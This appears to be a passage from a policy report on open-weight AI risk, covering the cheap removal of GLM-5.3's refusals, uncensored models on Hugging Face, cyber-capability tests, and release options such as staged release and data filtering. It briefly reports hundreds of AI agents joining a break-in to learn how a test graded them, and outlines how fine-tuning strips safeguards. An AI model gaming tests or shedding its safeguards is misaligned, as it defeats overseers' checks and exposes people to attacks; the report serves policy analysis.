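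In 2025 the team found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. It released its toolkit to make such tests easy. But the toolkit is public, so anyone can use it to remove safeguards, and one of its methods needs only 51 training examples. It therefore poses the same risk as an open pipeline, on a small scale.

### The price of removing GLM-5.3's refusals

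Anthropic has published figures for a much stronger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives details of Anthropic's tests on GLM-5.3. The technique that worked every time changed the model's weights, which took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. The original model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered version refused between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do the job for about $1,200. Rufus-Air's supervised fine-tuning would cost about $320,000 at a similar hourly rate, so removing refusals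 from a capable assistant is far cheaper than building one.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model so that it could strengthen its security controls, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Vonk reports that modified versions appeared online within days of the release, so the extra security work gave little protection against anyone prepared to alter the weights.

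### The supply of uncensored models

Most people who want an uncensored model can download one instead of making it. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 copies that other users had compressed and repackaged to run on ordinary computers.

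At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. This probably reduced the supply only slightly, because the average original has more than two copies, often under different accounts or on other sites.

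10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while security tools and document processing each made up 16%. 10a Labs judged 411 of the applications (25%) explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

The malicious category includes tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which needn't be criminal. An application's presence on GitHub also doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. The applications had collected about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or seven each on average. Most of them probably have few users, although stars may miss criminals, who have no reason to bookmark a tool in public. So the study shows that many people want models without refusals and can easily get them, but it doesn't measure how many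 people those models have harmed.

### Whether a simple tool lowered the barrier

One part of the study comes close to a natural experiment. Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

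People used the tool to make 132 originals in its first month, more than half of that month's total, and 54% of those published in early 2026. The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Of the people who used the tool, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that public tooling can make removing safeguards easier, but the tool probably did not cause the whole increase. If it produced 54% of 338 models a month, people using other methods produced about 155, which is still well above the earlier average of 89. That average covers almost two years, so it doesn't show any growth during that time. Developers were also releasing more open models to modify. 10a Labs dated each model by its publication but counted only those still online when it searched, so the counts for the early months omit any models that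 Hugging Face or the producers had since deleted.

The number of models is also a poor measure of what people can do with them. One account used the tool on 72 families of base models in 79 days, but a criminal who already has one good uncensored model gains little from having others.

Growth in applications followed a different schedule. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, a service that lets users download and run a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Easier access seems to have mattered more to application developers than a larger choice of models. AI coding assistants also improved in 2025, making every kind of application easier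 to write, and this may explain part of the rise.

Whether the tool counts as part of an alignment pipeline is debatable. It builds on published research into how models represent refusal, done partly for safety. But nobody needs it to turn a base model into an assistant, and it works on a finished model without the original data or training code. It would be just as useful if Ai2 and Hugging Face had never published a recipe. Older removal methods are more closely connected to open pipelines because they retrain the model with the same SFT and preference training. The before-and-after comparison therefore supports the general claim that packaging a technique spreads it, but provides little evidence about the effect of publishing Tülu 3.

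### How capable GLM-5.3 is at attacks

Several outside groups have tested what a user could do with GLM-5.3 when it does not refuse requests. Z.ai's extra post-training had improved the model's attack skills more than the company planned, and the groups confirmed a large improvement over GLM-5.2.

| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known bugs in a browser component | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
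| Anthropic: full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best American score: 44.4% |
| Irregular: multi-stage attacks, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Its best result for an openly available model |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the American standards agency NIST. Vonk takes Anthropic's and CAISI's figures from their reports. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the figures from Irregular, a security research company. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model in October and rated it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

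Anthropic's results make GLM-5.3 look nearly equal to a leading American model, while CAISI's make it look far behind. Much of the difference comes from which model each compared it with. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. CAISI used the best American score available in September. CAISI also counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", so the two agree that its release gave the public something new.

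Anthropic also had its own researchers use the model on real software in a closed setting. One researcher ran it on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known browser bug into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Because the users were experts, the sessions show how much of a specialist's time the model can save, but not what a beginner could do with it.

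Anthropic gains when people think open weights are dangerous, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute don't share that interest, and their results broadly agree with Anthropic's.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. During those months, defenders can use the best closed models to fix their software before attackers get similar abilities without monitoring or refusals. Estimates of the lag in cyber capability vary somewhat:

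| Source | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks to test particular skills, with five attempts at each. The longest simulated attack it describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far through it as Claude Opus 4.5 had, then stalled. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would be harder to attack.

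The CAISI figure for GLM-5.2 is derived from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model, released in June, as similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Epoch AI estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests, so the gap has narrowed. AISI estimates that a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money may prefer a weaker model that can make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude Opus. AISI's testers also found that safeguards barely hindered them.

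A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the time many organizations take to replace old software. But a single open release adds less harm if another company would soon have published equally capable weights.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

These assessments show what attackers could do with open models, but there is much less evidence of what they have done. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on 6 October 2026, Lambert observed that no serious attack had been publicly tied to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. A Spanish-language article on Donweb's company blog, *GLM-5.3*, reports that he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

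Lambert's observation is a useful check on the more alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. Victims may take weeks to discover a break-in, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider. If investigators can identify the model behind one serious attack in 20, the chance that they would have tied none of ten serious attacks using the model to it is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 50 attacks, the chance falls to 8%. The lack of attacks tied to the model by early October was therefore evidence against a large number of serious attacks, but there could easily have been a few.

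Three weeks later, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He describes "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people saw as the moment AI's cyber risks became real. He also mentions a suspected multi-billion-dollar theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that another hack is poor evidence of a new kind of harm in an industry with a long history of them. Reports that emergency responders were overstretched seemed to him to show the system working, since more people were trying to fix the flaws.

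Vulnerability disclosures are hard to interpret because flaws become public both when defenders find them and when attackers use them. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A surge in disclosures could therefore mean that software is getting safer, although attackers can use each published flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

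The October disclosures came within two months of Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model contributed to them. Defenders with access to closed models were also looking for flaws. Linking the disclosures to open weights would require evidence of which model people used to find or exploit each flaw.

### Defenders who use open models

Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face switched to one, GLM-5.2, to respond to a break-in after a commercial model refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the break-in to find out how a test was grading them. In this case a closed developer's controls failed, and an open model without close supervision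 helped with the response.

Security work often looks like an attack, since defenders have to read malicious code and check whether flaws are exploitable. A model that refuses requests because they look like attacks will sometimes refuse defenders. Some of the security tools that 10a Labs counted as ambiguous may exist because of such refusals.

Security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. There are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their own software before releasing it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled attacker can already get into almost any organization by traditional means. AI that helps deceive people, he adds, has been available for years without transforming how attackers work.

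Saxe concedes, however, that open models can become more useful to attackers than closed ones if someone removes the safety training and adds training for attacks. If skilled attackers gain little from AI, as he argues, most of the benefit to attackers goes to people who previously lacked the skill or patience. A bank with a security team may be better off overall, while a small firm that rarely updates its software is not.

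The defenders' case does not always require open weights either. Saxe himself wants companies to offer strong closed models widely and watch for abuse, and Glasswing helped defenders without a public release. Open weights are most valuable to defenders who are left out of such programmes or who get a refusal during an emergency.

### Harm from weights and harm from recipes

Almost all of this evidence concerns released weights. Z.ai kept the environments and data behind GLM-5.3's attack skills private, so the model did not come from an open recipe. The uncensored models that 10a Labs counted also came mainly from companies' releases. Western models were the source of 57% of them, and Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models made up 84% of that group where the source was identifiable. All other Western families combined, including any from Ai2, therefore account for only about 9%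 of the total. Alibaba's Qwen dominated the Chinese share.

People could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and removed its refusals for a few thousand dollars even if nobody had published a post-training recipe, as long as these companies had still released the weights of their assistants. If recipes had been public but strong weights had not, there would have been few capable models to remove refusals from.

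Open recipes have probably contributed somewhat to the removal of safeguards. Fine-tuning was a common way to remove refusals before the simple tool appeared, and public training code and data made it easier. 10a Labs classed 178 of the 12,360 repositories it found as malicious datasets, the component closest to a recipe, but it didn't measure how many models came from them. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, and its creator has used fine-tuning for at least some of those models. In 2023, open developers also deleted refusals from popular training sets.

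A recipe could matter much more to someone who wants to train a model specifically for attacks, as Saxe describes. That person would need suitable tasks, a reliable grader and a way to run reinforcement learning at some scale. Finished weights don't include any of these, but a complete public pipeline for training agents could provide most of them. None of the tests or attack reports so far documents anyone doing this with an open recipe, and the computing would still cost too much for most small groups.

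## What governance studies and rules say about releasing pipelines

Most evidence of misuse concerns finished weights, as do most rules and expert advice. Regulators and expert panels have written at length about when a company should let people download a model, but very little about when a group like Ai2 should publish the data and code used to train it. One method for assessing weights also works for training recipes, with some adjustment.

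### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk of deliberate misuse an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. By this measure, a model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds nothing, however alarming its answer looks. They adapted a procedure from computer security with six steps:

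1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. A lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. **Existing risk.** Work out how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the damage, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Show what open models change, given those risks and defences.
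5. **New defences.** Estimate how easily people could respond to the change, perhaps with the same models.
6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions on which the answer depends.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but the studies alone didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed how much risk open models add in two cases. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open image models, some of which ran on a phone, let people without technical skill make these images, and there were already known victims.

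The judgment about software flaws now looks out of date, given what GLM-5.3 can do. But Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind it, including that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so a reader in 2026 can see which part of the argument to revisit. Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that publish open models, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, though their finding about images hardly favoured their employers.

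### A preference-training recipe as a test case

Kapoor and colleagues define an open model by its weights alone. An assessor who applies their assessment steps to a recipe also has to ask which base models people will use it on.

Suppose a nonprofit wants to publish its DPO recipe for a model with 32 billion parameters. The release would include code, settings and 300,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of them about harmful requests. A company has already released the base model's weights.

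1. **Threat.** A fraud gang with some programming skill and a few thousand dollars wants a model that writes scam emails and never refuses. It could swap the labels on the refusal pairs and run the training.
2. **Existing risk.** The gang can already download one of thousands of uncensored models. It could also follow the Zephyr or Tülu 3 recipe, or pay an AI agent about $50 to build a small pipeline.
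3. **Existing defences.** Email filters look for scams whether a person or a model wrote them, and banks can hold suspicious payments.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** In the Rufus-Air pipeline, RLHF improved chat and creative writing but barely changed other skills. Better writing could help a scammer a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 gangs would use the recipe and that their scams would then earn 5% more. If all the gangs earn similar amounts, total losses rise by 0.1%.
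5. **New defences.** Existing filters should work about as well against the new emails, and a bank could use the recipe to train a scam detector. But the nonprofit could never withdraw the recipe.
6. **Uncertainty.** The estimate assumes that the method is already well known and that people apply it to models of about this strength. A stronger base model could give much better results, as Ai2 found with its SFT data. The nonprofit should therefore test its recipe on the strongest open base model it can afford, and test it again when a much better one appears.

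The added risk in this case is small, mainly because the gang has so many substitutes. It could be much larger if the recipe contained a method nobody else had found, or environments that train a model to exploit software, because there would then be no equivalent to find in the second step.

Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether the nonprofit should publish. If AI-assisted fraud cost $10 billion a year, a rise of 0.1% would add $10 million. The nonprofit has to weigh that against the chance that publishing leads to research like the work on Olmo 3's sycophancy, and the procedure has no way to compare the two. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their framework leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model and can't cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

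The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even when each one looks acceptable. If ten releases each raise a risk by 3%, the total rise is 34%. Comparing each release with the current baseline tends to hide this, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Somebody therefore has to compare today's risk with the risk several years ago, and no single developer has much reason to do so.

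### Other ways to get the benefits of openness

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines how far full release is needed to achieve three aims of openness: letting outsiders evaluate models, speeding up useful progress, and making control of AI less concentrated.

It acknowledged that open source had been good for most software and most AI up to then, but predicted that some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. It also described the comparison with software as misleading. Programmers can often fix a software bug quickly, while a flaw in a model may take long research to understand and have no simple fix. Even if there is a fix, a criminal who benefits from the flaw won't install it.

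The team's alternatives include releasing a model in stages, giving approved researchers deeper access, and paying large prizes for safety breakthroughs. Some benefits don't require releasing the model. For example, a laboratory could tightly control a drug-discovery model and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

Seger and colleagues paid more attention to recipes than most later writers. They noted that publishing the best training settings could make other people's models more capable and possibly more dangerous, and that code for cleaning and loading data saves work for anyone trying to reproduce a model. They recommended that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities agree on detailed rules for releasing each component, based on what people can do with different combinations of them. But their main risk analysis concerns models whose weights are public.

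Secrecy about a pipeline can hinder research. A team measuring the effect of instruction tuning left InstructGPT and GPT-3 out of one comparison because it couldn't tell whether the two models differed in other ways, or even whether they shared a base model. Paid access to both would not have solved the problem, but a few sentences from OpenAI about how it trained them might have. A company can therefore help some research by disclosing facts about its pipeline without publishing the pipeline.

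### What governments and expert panels conclude

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor open models and act as they improved. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are roughly the kind of monitoring the NTIA recommended. They cover finished models, and the government would have to train a model with a recipe to test it in a similar way.

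The *International AI Safety Report*, which had over 100 expert contributors and advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries, makes no specific policy recommendations. In its section on open weights, Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, the two most open of which include training data and code. They say that sharing these brings extra benefits because outsiders can understand and adapt a model better, but their discussion of risk is about weights. This is a notable gap because they also report that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training. If so, the methods and data used in post-training deserve their own risk assessment.

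The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For open-weight models, it calls for tests of deliberate retraining for harm, careful filtering of training data, better ways to make models forget dangerous skills, and tools to trace where a harmful model came from. None of these priorities concerns the release of recipes, but the agenda also calls for research that connects a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Outsiders can do this research, as Goodfire did with Olmo 3, only if the developer publishes its training data.

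The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, saves some open developers money by exempting them from paperwork. A company that offers a general-purpose model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare most of the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish its training code or full dataset, so a developer that withholds both gets the same exemption as Ai2, which releases them. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

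The Act can also make someone who modifies a model responsible for it as a new provider. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission suggested in July 2025 checking whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. Few people who apply an open recipe to someone else's base model would reach that level. Even Olmo 3's post-training took only about a fifth as long as its base training.

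A compute-based test also misses some of the changes that matter most for safety, since removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost only a few thousand dollars. Someone who publishes a recipe without a model would probably not count as a provider, because the duties are tied to models.

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. In their framework, from November 2026, they suggest judging a release by four things:

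- where people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it can do after someone has retrained it
- how well society could withstand the harm

A developer then puts the model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model openly, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. A capability that is acceptable in a paid service may be too dangerous in open weights, because the developer can no longer watch for abuse.

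The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier. Its most relevant advice for recipes is that developers should repeat safety tests after any important change in training data or post-training methods. By this advice, Z.ai should have retested GLM-5.3 because of its new environments, even though the base model had not changed. Z.ai brought practical experience to the framework, but it was also helping to write standards for its own releases.

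Toh and Jain are among the few who mention open recipes directly. They propose three tiers of access based on a system's capability, autonomy and purpose. In the lowest tier, which is for education, they recommend open weights and, where feasible, open training recipes. Tiered access works for weights, but people could apply a recipe from the lowest tier to a much stronger base model.

### Releasing some components and withholding others

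The simplest compromise is to publish the parts of a pipeline that mostly help safety research and hold back those that mostly add capability. The evidence from earlier pipelines suggests a division along these lines:

| Component | Capability it spreads | Safety research that needs it | Possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Very little | Finding out why models refuse harmless requests | Publish |
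| Code for safety tests | Very little | Comparing models and training stages | Publish, but keep some test questions private |
| Reward model | Some, mostly in style | Studying which answers score well and why | Publish unless it rewards dangerous skills |
| General preference data | Some | Tracing sycophancy and weakened refusals | Publish if the method is already well known |
| Long reasoning and agent records | A lot | Finding where bad habits enter during SFT | Compare with what is already public |
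| Environments that reward software exploits | A lot | Studying how attack skills develop | Share only with vetted groups |

The top row has the best support. Tülu 3 kept its other skills when Ai2 left out the safety prompts, so someone with only those prompts would gain little capability. The audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data shows that researchers can learn something important from this kind of data alone.

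But safety problems can also come from data that a developer doesn't label as safety data. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic because of general preference data that compared a large Qwen model with a small one. If Ai2 had withheld that data, outsiders could have measured the sycophancy but not found its cause. Dangerous capabilities can also come from ordinary training, as when Z.ai's training on general software work improved GLM-5.3's ability to attack. A developer can probably separate refusal data from capability data, but would have much more trouble dividing programming environments into safe and dangerous ones.

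A developer that chooses what to withhold also has a conflict of interest, because its most dangerous data is often its most valuable. It can protect a commercial secret and call this a safety measure. Toh and Jain prefer to leave such decisions to an independent body rather than to developers or regulators, and they compare its role to that of the group that maintains the internet's technical standards. Such a body could inspect withheld data and judge whether the stated danger is real, though it would need to keep up with new methods.

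### Staged release

A developer can also release a model gradually. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, July 2026), published about two weeks after the company released its first open-weight model, Inkling, suggests first letting a small group query the model through a monitored service, then opening that service to the public. Later, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's machines. The company would then publish the weights if the evidence at each stage supported it. Security teams would get early access so that they could fix their software, and vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals.

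The fine-tuning stage matters most for open recipes. A customer could apply a public DPO recipe to a strong model without holding the weights, while the company hosting the model watched for abuse and could close the account, which limits what people can do with a recipe that is already public. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, Tinker, so the plan would also bring it customers.

There is little evidence about how well staged release works. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Seger and colleagues note that OpenAI used the staged release to let research institutions study the model's biases and ways to detect its text. Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model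 Risk Management*, found no mention of staged release in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, which Tse and colleagues use as an example, but altered versions appeared within days of the weights' release. The number of serious flaws Z.ai's security partners fixed during the delay would be a better measure of success, since no delay can stop people from removing refusals later.

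The Effective Altruism Forum post *staged release* argues that most new models improve only slightly on existing ones, so releasing them gradually has little benefit. It limits this argument to the period before small advances become dangerous. GLM-5.3's large gain in attack skills suggests that this period may be over for hacking. The argument still applies to most recipes, which make small changes to known methods. If a recipe uses a new method, the developer could let outside testers try it on several base models before publishing it.

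Thinking Machines says it hasn't decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, the company makes each decision by its own judgment.

### Vetted access

Developers could give approved researchers material that they withhold from the public. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers check each applicant's identity, funding and plans, and mark each copy of the weights to trace leaks. Project Glasswing shows that selective access can help defenders.

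Vetted access is vulnerable to leaks. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them about a week later. A recipe is even harder to contain, because its code and settings fit in a small file and anyone who has read it can describe the method. Vetted access therefore works better for large datasets and environments than for ideas.

A developer could reduce this risk by running the experiments itself. An outside researcher would submit a changed dataset, the developer would train a model on it, and the researcher would test the model through a private service. However, the developer would have to pay for the work, and the researcher would have to trust that the developer had followed the instructions.

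A company that controls access also influences the research. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", in which outsiders do careful work but can ask only the questions the company permits. Companies may favour people who support their commercial interests, and researchers may not know what to request because they don't know what the company has. Seger and colleagues suggest that an outside body decide who gets access and how much, and mention the British government's AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, as a possible model.

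### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep a model from learning it, so there is less for a later user to unlock than in a model that has only been trained to refuse. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data used to train a base model. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

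That is a large improvement over a weak baseline. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard added after training that has survived more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo its safeguards. The attacker's larger obstacle may be finding suitable training text, which is easy for some subjects and hard for others.

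Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can limit knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little to control simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. It is not yet clear whether filtering can remove hacking skills without also removing the skills that defenders need. A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien's team put relevant text in the prompt, their filtered model answered questions about biological threats well. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a model with strong general reasoning could work out some of what the filter removed.

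The Singapore group says filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model, and the international report and the November framework are similarly positive. These endorsements are not fully independent, because all three rely heavily on *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote that paper, also helped write the first two documents and commented on the third. Anthropic has separately reported success in filtering dangerous scientific material, which is better confirmation.

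Filtering dangerous material out of training data could make open recipes safer to publish. A DPO recipe can reverse a model's refusals, but it can't supply detailed biological knowledge that is in neither the base model nor the preference data. The developer would have to filter its post-training data too, because modern SFT collections contain millions of long answers from stronger models. In the Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers share filters. Filters are easy to pass on, and they remove material that no developer benefits from having. Sharing them carries some risk, because a program that recognizes dangerous text could also help someone collect it.

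Data filtering is one area where safety researchers need more detail about developers' methods. Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare filtering results because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation they used. They argue that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Casper's co-authors include Seger, who had argued against opening the most capable models, and Bommasani, who had called for better evidence that open models add risk.
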